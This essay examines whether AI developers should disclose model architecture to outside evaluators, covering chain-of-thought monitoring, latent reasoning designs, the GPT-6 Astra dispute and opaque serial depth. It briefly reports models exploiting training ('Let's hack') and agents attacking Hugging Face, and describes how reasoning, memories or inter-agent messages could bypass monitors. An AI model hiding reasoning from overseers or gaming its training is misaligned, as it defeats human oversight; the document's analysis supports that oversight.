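# Should AI companies disclose architecture details to external evaluators so that latent reasoning capacity can be verified?

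## How AI models reason in text and in hidden states

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, solve hard problems partly by writing out their reasoning. Developers read this text, or have a second AI model read it, to catch a model cheating on a task or trying to sabotage one. Some designs let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numerical states that nobody can read. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or informally "neuralese". A design's latent reasoning capacity is how much latent reasoning it permits, whether or not the model uses it.

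Outsiders mostly cannot tell how much latent reasoning a model can do. Frontier AI companies keep much of their models' architecture secret, including how many layers a model has, how they connect, whether any repeat, and what passes from one step to the next. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), asked companies to report regularly on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow and to have outsiders verify the reports.

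### Why long reasoning has to surface as text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To produce the next token, it turns each token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer first pulls in information from earlier positions in the text (the "attention" step) and then transforms the result with a small neural network. The lists passed between layers are the model's hidden states. The model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass, and in an ordinary model it yields one token.

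Each layer of a model must wait for the previous one to finish, so a model with 100 layers gets at most 100 consecutive layer-steps in a forward pass, however much it computes in parallel within each layer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes this depth as how far a model can think in a single step, and notes that even today's frontier models cannot solve a complex problem in one go.

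A model cannot get round the limit by spreading a hidden calculation over many passes. It stores intermediate results for earlier positions in the KV cache, and later passes can read them. However, *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model computes layer ℓ for the current token, it can read earlier positions only as they stood at layers below ℓ. Later tokens can use a result from layer 60 only from layer 61 upwards, so a hidden calculation can continue at later tokens but cannot feed its results back into layer 1.

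The token a model chooses can carry information from the top layer back to the bottom. It becomes the next input, and the information it expresses passes through every layer again. If a problem needs a chain of 1,000 consecutive steps, each taking one layer, and the model has 100 layers, the chain has to pass through a written token at least nine times.

A chain of thought makes heavy use of this loop, since the model writes intermediate results for itself before it answers. Over T tokens and L layers, the longest possible chain of sequential computation grows to roughly T × L steps, which is why the technique made models so much more capable. But each token carries little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a hidden state made of 2,560 numbers. A model that reasons in text has to compress its state into a token at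 every step, and much of the research on latent reasoning tries to avoid that compression.

### The case for reading the chain of thought, and its weak points

The narrow text channel is useful for safety because people can read what goes through it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) made this argument, with about forty contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Redwood Research and elsewhere. The paper gave two reasons why a monitor might catch misbehaviour in a chain of thought. The first is that a model *needs* to write its reasoning down to succeed at hard enough tasks. The second is that it may still have a *propensity* to do so on easier tasks, which can also help a monitor but is less reliable.

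Their central claim, the "externalized reasoning property", is that models built on the transformer (the layered design above, which nearly all frontier systems use) must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks. It also holds that humans can, by default, understand what the models write there. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but the readability comes from training, because models learn from human text and tend to keep using words as humans do. The architecture doesn't prevent a model from giving tokens private meanings. Knowing it could therefore settle, at best, whether long reasoning has to pass through text, but not whether the text means what it seems to mean.

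Chain-of-thought monitoring does work in practice. Models caught exploiting flaws in their training have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that see only a model's actions and final outputs do far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. But Korbak and colleagues cautioned that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning happens elsewhere, and that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning. They left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but thought many of them probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

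They called the opportunity fragile because it depends on how companies build and train models now. Heavy reinforcement learning rewards right answers however the model reached them, so the model's writing could drift away from legible English. Developers might also train the chain of thought to be shorter or more presentable, making it a worse record of how the model reached its decision. Rewarding final answers that look good could unintentionally change the chain of thought too, since the same weights produce both. These kinds of training affect what the model writes, while a new architecture could remove its need to write out its reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak called a move to such architectures "probably most worrying".

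The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, warned in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate the ability to monitor AI reasoning through chains of thought. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring relies on were weakening in AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than the institute had expected. Training may be able to counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that models trained explicitly for monitorability became easier to monitor. The paper also treats missing information as the most acute kind of failure, because no monitor can recover information that the text doesn't contain.

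### Designs that let reasoning bypass text

**Looped transformers** run some of their layers several times before producing a token, a technique known as recurrent depth. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, showed that it works in a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Their model has two layers that take in the text, four core layers that repeat, and two that produce the output. With r loops the effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2, so 32 loops give the eight layers an effective depth of 132. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model would work at many depths, and it did better on reasoning benchmarks with more loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop adds delay and, in standard implementations, uses more memory. Looping raises the limit on hidden reasoning by a definite factor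 but does not remove it. OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

**Continuous thoughts** can let a model reason without writing any text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method in which the model switches into a latent mode at a marker. In this mode, it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Each such "thought" adds a full pass through the model's layers, so the hidden chain grows for as long as the latent mode lasts. In small experiments, Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, an old and weak model, in stages, replacing written reasoning steps with continuous ones. On a logic test that requires searching through a web of relationships, it beat the same model trained to reason in words. When they forced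 the model back into words midway, they found signs that one continuous thought can hold several candidate next steps at once. This technique could give a monitor some insight into the hidden reasoning, but much less than written reasoning would.

**Full-bandwidth transformers** write text as usual but also pass hidden states from one step to the next. At each step, the model built by Wang and colleagues takes as input a blend of the token it has just written and the top layer's hidden state. Their one-billion-parameter models matched or nearly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, while using less than 1% more computation per token. The researchers stress that the longest chain of computation stays at the same order of magnitude, about T × L steps for T tokens and L layers. The change is still large for a monitor, because the whole chain can run through hidden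 states while the model writes normal-looking text. In an ordinary model, any chain longer than L steps has to pass through a token. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built a similar model at Microsoft that carries a hidden state from each token to the next as a kind of memory.

**Opaque memories** extend the problem beyond a single conversation. An AI agent on a long job needs notes. An investigator can read them afterwards if the agent stores them as text, but nobody can read them if it stores them as lists of numbers. Research on passing such numerical memories between segments of a text goes back to at least 2022. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report that AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues counted memory architectures among five sources of evidence that overseers use today. Based partly on 25 expert interviews, they concluded that the foundations of current oversight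 are likely to erode unless someone intervenes.

**Agents that exchange internal states** raise the same difficulty between models. Teams of AI agents now mostly send each other written messages, which a monitor can read, but they could instead pass hidden states or parts of their KV caches. Redwood Research warns that sharing cache could allow worrying hidden communication while adding very little depth. A company could therefore report an innocuous depth for each model even if nobody can follow what its agents communicate to each other.

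### What a company could share, and with whom

"Disclosing the model" can mean several things. Geiping and colleagues published nearly everything about their model, so it serves as an example. Its *architecture description* takes a few pages and gives the layer counts, the width of the hidden states, and how the components connect. That is enough to calculate the figure of 132 by hand. Its *source code* implements the design and trains the model, and includes engineering detail that has no bearing on depth. Its *weights* are the 3.5 billion numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and the code can run the model.

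An architecture description is enough for counting a model's steps if it includes the number of loops, a setting that can change from one pass to the next without any change to the weights. With four loops, the same model has an effective depth of 20. A company that described its layers truthfully but left out how many loops it allows in use would disclose rather little. No architecture description shows what a model does with its depth, and finding that out requires experiments on the trained model.

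External evaluators, which are organizations outside the developer that test or audit its models, would receive the information. One is METR, a nonprofit whose *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) concerns how reliably AI monitors detect attempted sabotage. Another is UK AISI, a British government body set up in 2023, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems that it has studied. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence does comparable work for the federal government.

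These bodies usually get to use a model, often before its release. They set it tasks and study what it writes and does, which doesn't require knowing how many layers it has. Sometimes they get more access than a customer would. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. In the same round of tests, AISI published results for a model code-named DERWENT without revealing whose it was, so evaluators already keep some developer information confidential.

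The access is also precarious. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers said they were getting far less time with models before release. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers, so it depends on their cooperation.

Disclosing a design to an evaluator differs from publishing it because the evaluator can keep the design confidential and publish only a conclusion. Redwood Research's proposal would involve even less disclosure. It wants companies to publish a measure called opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through something people can interpret. It thinks an evaluator could verify the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.

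The question is whether a frontier developer should confidentially give a body such as METR or AISI enough detail about its models' layers, loops and hidden channels to check the company's account of how much reasoning its architectures allow a model to do without writing it out as text. This includes models that the company uses only internally. Verifying the account would show what a design permits, but it would not show that any model's chain of thought is honest.

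## The case for independent checks, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AI researchers argued publicly for several days about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which none of them could examine. Nearly everything outsiders knew about its design came from one anonymous source and one sentence by an OpenAI executive.

### The report and the alarm

On September 1, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim identified the technique as recurrent depth, which loops a model's layers. The article also reported, according to 董's Chinese summary, *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, that OpenAI was limiting the number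 of loops so that Astra's chain of thought would stay visible. 董 adds that the major labs were all discussing the technique, and that Anthropic and Google might well adopt something similar.

Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless", since investigators had needed chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several of the experts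 worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka was more sceptical and thought the reporter might have misunderstood the method or meant a different one. Looping adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do, and a company would get the same effect by training a larger model.

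Outsiders had almost no way to check any of this. OpenAI had not released the model or described its design, and the term "recurrent depth" does not indicate how much hidden reasoning a model can do. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post published the next day, notes that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. GPT-3, an ordinary model from 2020, had 96 layers without looping, nearly three-quarters of the depth that Geiping and colleagues' model reaches with 32 loops. Even if the article was entirely accurate, readers could not tell from it whether Astra was unusually deep.

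### Pachocki's reply

A few hours after the article appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The one technical detail he gave was that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the length of the longest chain of consecutive operations. If Pachocki was right, Astra can do at most about twice as much step-by-step computation per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023, and it still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. He had some credibility on this subject because he had co-written a 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues that argued for preserving readable chains of thought.

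But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. It described GPT-3's architecture in detail in 2020, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites that disclosure in arguing for a return to such openness. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left the architecture out, citing competition and safety. An unconfirmed leak that year put GPT-4 at 120 layers. If the leak was accurate and Pachocki was counting layers, Astra's effective depth could be anything from 60 to 240 layers. Outsiders could not check the ratio or GPT-4's depth.

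The ratio of two models' depths is much the same whether one counts layers or operations, as long as one uses the same method for both models. The counts themselves differ, because each layer involves several consecutive operations. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger put GPT-3 at about 400 operations, or roughly four per layer.

Some of the alarmed researchers changed their minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's effects, had called the report "very bad if true", but he called Pachocki's statement great news because it implied only a minor increase in hidden depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also describes the situation as less gloomy than the first reactions suggested, and offers a guess, based on the ratio, that Astra runs three or four loops. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind,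 was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, though he thought a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad.

Greenblatt was only partly satisfied. He welcomed the transparency but pointed out that the statement was consistent with Astra having a "dial", currently set to a low depth, that OpenAI could easily turn up. He wanted to know three things:

- whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training
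- whether Astra showed an unusually large jump in what it can do without writing out its reasoning
- whether the new design would make it natural to scale up depth in later models

Outsiders can investigate the second question once a model is public, as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* later did. The other two questions are about the model's design, and neither can be answered from Pachocki's ratio.

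Another critic objected to the standard being applied. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* distinguishes two norms that companies might be expected to follow. Under a categorical norm, a model may not loop its hidden states at all, so text remains the only way to extend a chain of reasoning. Under a threshold norm, hidden reasoning is acceptable up to some number of steps. Pachocki's defence makes sense only under the second norm, and nobody had agreed on the number. The post compares this to road traffic, where "a speed limit without a number isn't a limit at all". The two norms also call for different disclosures. An evaluator could confirm that a company respects the categorical norm by checking that nothing loops, without revealing any figure. Checking the threshold norm requires a figure for the depth of hidden reasoning, a method of counting it and a limit.

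### What OpenAI has confirmed

News outlets disagreed about how much OpenAI had conceded. Hashim noted that Pachocki had not denied using recurrence in Astra, and that OpenAI referred back to his post when asked for more detail. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* also found no denial. Kahn went further, writing that Pachocki and several colleagues had said OpenAI limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would amount to confirming that Astra loops. A day later, Mills (2026) wrote in Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting.

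OpenAI's formal documents did not clear this up. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safety report that accompanied the release on September 3. Its section on the model's data and training describes data filtering and reinforcement learning but gives no layer count and does not mention loops. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which its researchers attribute to greater intelligence and not to architecture. OpenAI amended the card several times that month, and none of the changes it lists concerns the model's design.

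Kahn also reported that Pachocki had promised to share more details of Astra's architecture. Pachocki's post on X promised only to explain why monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He did so on September 6 in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which discussed why OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" but did not describe Astra's design. Three days later, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was still writing about "architecture rumors". He had been using the released model for days but had not learned from it how it was built.

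### What a check would have added

An outright lie from Pachocki would have been risky, because many people at OpenAI must know how Astra works and someone with inside knowledge had just talked to a reporter. But his statement fits many different designs, including a model that cannot usefully run more than three loops and one that OpenAI trained to run thirty and currently limits to three.

An evaluator could have asked the follow-up questions: whether any layer repeats, what the highest number of loops is in use and in training, whether anything other than text carries results from one token to the next, and how OpenAI counted GPT-4. Publishing a few sentences about the answers would have dealt with much of Greenblatt's worry about a dial. It would not have satisfied someone who holds that any looping breaks the norm, because that person's dispute with OpenAI isn't about a fact.

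The ability to add loops may also matter less than critics feared. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes an AI-written survey of published looped models, in which loop counts fall as models grow. The 3.5-billion-parameter model by Geiping and colleagues averaged 32 loops in training, a later model called Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, uses two. In one set of experiments, standard looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. If frontier models behave the same way, OpenAI could not gain much by adding loops. But these models are far smaller than Astra, and outsiders know their loop counts only because their developers published them.

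The case for tracking architecture is older than the Astra dispute. In UK AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways overseers could lose their ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. Some of the most serious involve architecture. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, warns that designs that let models reason in hidden internal states would severely weaken current monitoring if they emerged. Methods that read a model's internal states directly might one day compensate, but they are not yet mature.

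The finding most relevant to disclosure is that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing. Architecture is an obvious example, because a company can change it between models without telling anybody. However, the evidence is expert judgement, and the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures will replace text-based reasoning. A reader who expects text-based reasoning to survive will see less urgency in checking for this change. Still, the disagreement is a reason to want reports from inside companies, because they would give the earliest evidence of which side is right.

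### Racing on a false belief

Pachocki's post itself contained an argument for disclosure. If rivals wrongly believe that OpenAI has given up readable reasoning for better performance, they may decide they have to do the same. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, called a race based on this false belief "incredibly stupid". An outside body could make this mistake less likely, because rivals have more reason to believe its findings than a competitor's claims.

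This argument works only when the finding is reassuring. If an evaluator had found and published that Astra's hidden depth was twenty times GPT-4's, every other company would have learned that it was behind. Even a reassuring finding could encourage imitation by showing that a leading lab had looped its layers a little without serious consequences, which was the precedent Kahn's experts feared. According to 董, the labs were already discussing recurrent depth because it makes a model perform like a much larger one. Correcting a false belief about OpenAI would not remove that incentive.

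The argument that verification would prevent a race is stronger when companies are trying to agree on a limit. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote during the dispute that he would love frontier labs to coordinate on a commitment never to train a frontier-scale recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model. Each company that signs such a commitment gives up some performance and has to trust the others to do the same. If a single anonymous report can convince half the field that a signatory has broken it, the agreement won't last long. A trusted evaluator with access to each company's design could tell the others whether that company was keeping to the limit. This gives companies a self-interested reason to disclose, which more general appeals to openness do not.

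### The public's stake, and the cost of waiting

Redwood Research, in a proposal published nine days after The Information's article, acknowledged that its reporting scheme would mean sharing some intellectual property. It argued that seeing how companies trade performance against monitorability is strongly in the public interest. The benefits of that trade go largely to the company, because recurrent depth gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model, and Kahn notes that many businesses are complaining about the price of the best AI. Much of the risk of an unmonitored model falls on others, such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI designed the agents that attacked it.

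OpenAI acknowledges a trade-off. In its system card, it promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", though Gizmodo points out that the company did not explain how it would define the limit. Redwood asks companies to publish their policy for making these decisions and roughly how much they invest in the riskier designs, such as the share of research computing and the number of researchers.

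A fair objection to relying on architecture alone is that the public cares about whether a model can be monitored, and architecture is only one influence on this. If evaluators can measure monitorability by testing the model, they may not need to know its architecture. But test results don't reveal the company's design choices. If monitorability drops from one model to the next, outsiders cannot tell whether the company accepted a design that hides more reasoning or the model simply got smarter. The public might reasonably tolerate one of these causes and not the other.

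The timing of disclosure also matters. The Information reported that Astra might loop its layers after OpenAI had trained the model and two days before its release, too late for the argument that followed to affect Astra's design. Redwood wants its reports to cover internal prototypes that companies have scaled up significantly, partly because an insufficiently monitorable design is easier to abandon early in research. Later, a company will have paid for the training run, built products on the model and perhaps designed its next model along the same lines.

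The difference between checking early and checking late is especially large for looped models. Making an ordinary model deeper means training a deeper model, which is slow and expensive. In the comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the author points out that a developer can train a looped model with few loops and hope that it will work with many more, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The important decision is therefore the early one to build a model that can loop, since adding loops later may need little further training. An evaluator who sees only finished models arrives after that decision and may not be told if the developer adds loops.

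The point about cost, though, shows only that *someone* should review designs early, and that could be the company's own safety staff. Outsiders add something only if their findings can change what the company does. A confidential report that the company is free to ignore would not save any money. Early disclosure also covers the designs that a company most wants to keep from its competitors, so the argument about secrecy is hardest to settle here.

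### Auditors instead of arguments on X

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who had joined OpenAI, thought the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" was false. But he did not blame the critics alone, because people were judging complicated technical claims on social media with "almost no ground-truth information about what is actually happening". He compared this to investors arguing online about every listed company's finances without audited accounts. Ball wanted independent, safety-minded experts to scrutinise architectural decisions at OpenAI and the other labs and to give the government and the public their candid views. He thought legislation should establish this through audits and preferably also technical assessments.

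This came from someone at the company under suspicion, and Pachocki made a related argument a few days later. He proposed that companies' voluntary safety frameworks should develop into widely mandated safety bars that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He did not say whether these auditors should see architectures.

Ball's comparison with accounting is partly right, because financial auditors see a great deal of private information and publish only a short opinion, roughly as an evaluator would under confidential disclosure. But accountants work to common standards that settle what counts as revenue or debt, whereas AI companies have no agreed way of reporting hidden depth and no agreed level at which it becomes worrying. An auditor could have settled whether to believe Pachocki's ratio by confirming it. People would still have argued about what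 it meant, because the auditor could not have said whether twice GPT-4's depth was safe.

Evaluators would also need more freedom to publish than they have now. *Total research transparency would be nice* was written by someone who had just run a months-long process to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. It criticizes the current norm, under which evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to make public. An expert working under that norm could examine an architecture thoroughly and still be unable to give the candid view that Ball had in mind.

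### Whether the voluntary statement was enough

A defender of the present system could draw the opposite lesson from September. One sentence from Pachocki, written within hours and without any auditor, calmed much of the alarm. Well-informed people such as Larsen believed it and revised their views. The fear about Astra's current depth, at least, had been excessive, and the company corrected it faster than any outside review could have.

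Speed is an advantage, and an audit regime that stopped companies from replying quickly would lose it. But OpenAI was replying to a leak. It had not told the public that it was considering recurrent depth, and when it released Astra two days later, it left the architecture out of the system card. Without the anonymous source, it would probably have made no statement. If outsiders depend on leaks, they will hear only about designs that worry an employee enough to call a journalist.

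Pachocki also had a reassuring number to give. A company whose model had twenty times GPT-4's depth would have good reason to say nothing or change the subject. Since companies don't normally publish these figures, outsiders can infer very little from their silence. If companies reported regularly, one that stopped, or refused to let anyone verify its figure, would attract suspicion. The episode shows that a voluntary statement can work when a company has good news and is under pressure to share it, but it is poor evidence about the cases that worry people most.

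The statement did weaken the possible objection that depth figures are too secret to release, since Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was willing to publish a rough one for the company's best model. Redwood Research suggests reporting depth in almost the same form, as a multiple of the depth of a model with public weights. If Pachocki had compared Astra with such a model instead of GPT-4, anyone could have worked out roughly how deep he was claiming it was, though they would still have had to take his word for the multiple.

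## Calculating hidden reasoning capacity from an architecture

Pachocki gave a ratio between Astra and GPT-4 without specifying how OpenAI had counted either model's depth. The obvious method is to count layers. But "layer" is an informal term, so two companies could each report 100 layers and mean rather different things. A model rescales its numbers between its main steps, and an engineer could count this as a layer or ignore it. An attention step also involves more consecutive work than a simple multiplication, though each might be counted as one layer.

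In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a stricter count in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a model's calculation into elementary steps and mark the points where the model outputs something readable. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps that avoids every marked point.

### From a network to a circuit

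A circuit here is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers travel along wires into gates, and each gate performs one simple operation and passes the result forward, never back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow gates that combine two numbers, for example by adding them or picking the larger, and gates that transform a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path.

Depth counts only the steps that must happen in sequence. If each gate can add only two numbers, adding eight numbers takes three rounds: four additions side by side, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so a sum over 16,384 numbers takes only 14. Making a model wider therefore adds very little depth, while each extra layer adds its full depth. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including a standard form of planning under uncertainty, have no shallow circuit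 of practical size. If they are right, a shallow model would struggle to do much of that planning in one forward pass, however wide it is.

Many different circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P), where C ranges over the circuits that compute the function f and P over the paths in each circuit. A company therefore can't change its model's depth by rewriting the software that runs it. The definition also limits the circuit's size, which may grow only polynomially with the model's number of parameters. Without that limit, a table listing the output for every possible input would count as a circuit, and a very deep model could be classified as shallow.

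A model that writes 500 tokens runs 500 times, so the circuit for its whole output contains 500 connected copies of the network. If the tokens count as readable, the opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one token to another that doesn't pass through a third. In an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of a single forward pass, no matter how long the chain of thought is.

### Upper bounds and the figures for Gemma

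Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, since that would mean ruling out every shallower one. An upper bound is much easier to find, because the depth of any correct circuit is one, and the network's code already describes a correct circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' algorithm starts at each readable point and works back through the operations that feed into it, stopping when it reaches another readable point. At each operation, it adds that operation's depth to the depth of its deepest input. The largest total is the bound.

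They illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function again (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for a depth of 3 and a total of 9.

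For Google's Gemma 3 models, whose code and weights are public, they worked out the bounds by hand and also wrote a program to calculate them:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Checking a new architecture by hand can take several hours, but the program runs in seconds. Its estimates are about 28% too high because it misses shortcuts. For example, it counts adding a constant to a long sum as a separate step, although the constant could be included in that sum. The program needs the model's code but not its trained weights, so a company could run it on a design before paying to train the model.

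A low upper bound proves that a model is shallow, but a high one may come from a deep model or from a careless count. The program's results for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, show how upper bounds can mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran the program on such a model with 11 billion active parameters and got an upper bound of 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that the design probably reduces depth, but their model also had only 28 layers and they evaluated it on a much shorter text.

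The program later gave the opposite impression when Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used it on the newer Gemma 4 family. It calculated a depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a conventional model with 31 billion. The program had counted the work of sorting tokens into batches for each expert, which is done only for efficiency and later undone. An auditor who didn't know this would have thought the mixture-of-experts model was about 50% deeper.

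### Redwood's rules for what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that choice to the user. They suggested either testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point, or asking whether the developer trained the model to imitate human writing there.

Redwood Research turned the second idea into a set of rules in September 2026, alongside its reporting proposal, and later released them as a paper. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call a readable point "natural-language-rooted" and the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. They wanted a company to be able to calculate it before training, from the architecture, the training plan and how it intends to run the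 model. The rules therefore depend on where a model's outputs come from, regardless of what those outputs look like.

The model must have learned to produce human-understandable material at that point during pre-training, the stage in which it learns to imitate existing text. The material can be prose, code, images or audio. A channel that a developer trains from scratch without human material does not qualify. Outputs copied from another model qualify if that model's outputs do, because companies often train one model on another's writing. A shallow model could learn bad habits from a deep one in this way, such as hiding messages in its text, so the researchers want companies to flag the practice.

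The developer must not add new kinds of output. Coconut breaks this rule by passing on hidden states. "Abstract chain of thought", in which a model reasons in extra tokens that have no human meaning, also breaks it, as do methods that feed back a blend of several candidate tokens. The full-bandwidth transformer is a subtler case because its written tokens may well qualify, but the longest path runs through its hidden states.

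The developer must not teach the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. Otherwise, a company could use a "natural language autoencoder" as a loophole. Researchers can train these to turn a model's hidden states into text and back again. The company could build a latent reasoning model, insert an autoencoder between its steps, and point out that everything now passes through words. If the text were long enough to reconstruct the hidden states almost perfectly, it would be a private code written in English words.

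Training must not send gradients through the point. Gradients are the signals used to adjust each part of a network to improve the final result. In an ordinary language model, they stop at each token because a token is either picked or not, with nothing in between. If they could pass through, training could adjust what the model passes on to suit the next step, even if humans could no longer understand it. Wang and colleagues let gradients flow back into the hidden states their model carries from one token to the next. Sheffield and colleagues think the other rules probably make this rule redundant, but they state it separately because it covers such a likely route to unreadable reasoning.

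These rules are permissive. A model's NLS depth stays the same under heavy reinforcement learning, penalties for long reasoning and even direct training on the chain of thought, or if the chain of thought has decayed into gibberish. Calculating NLS depth therefore doesn't show how well it predicts monitorability.

### The formula and an invented example

Sheffield and colleagues also used more powerful gates. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ of them. With these gates, they calculated 1,954 steps for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the 4,490 that Google DeepMind's researchers had calculated by hand. They packed two 16-bit numbers into one value, fused several small operations into a single gate, and ran the rescaling steps in parallel with other work. A layer that looks back over only 512 tokens takes 73 steps in their count, compared with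 169 in the earlier one.

A depth figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the counting method. Redwood Research wants companies to publish their method and apply it to open-weight models too, including any shortcut that lowers the figure for their own model. Companies can then report their model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, which removes most of the effect of the counting method.

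For a standard transformer with L layers, a hidden size of d (the length of the list of numbers for each token) and a context length of S tokens, the approximation is:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Nearly all the depth comes from long sums. Each layer performs three sums over the hidden size d, one over the context, one over the size of an attention head (a subunit of the attention step), and one over the width of the small network that follows. The more general version of the formula has a separate term for each of these and a constant of 8. Attention heads of size 128 contribute 7, the base-2 logarithm of 128. An inner network four times as wide as the hidden size contributes the logarithm of d plus 2, so the constant becomes 8 + 7 + 2 = 17. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × 76 = 1,976, which is very close to the detailed count even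 though the model does not quite match those proportions.

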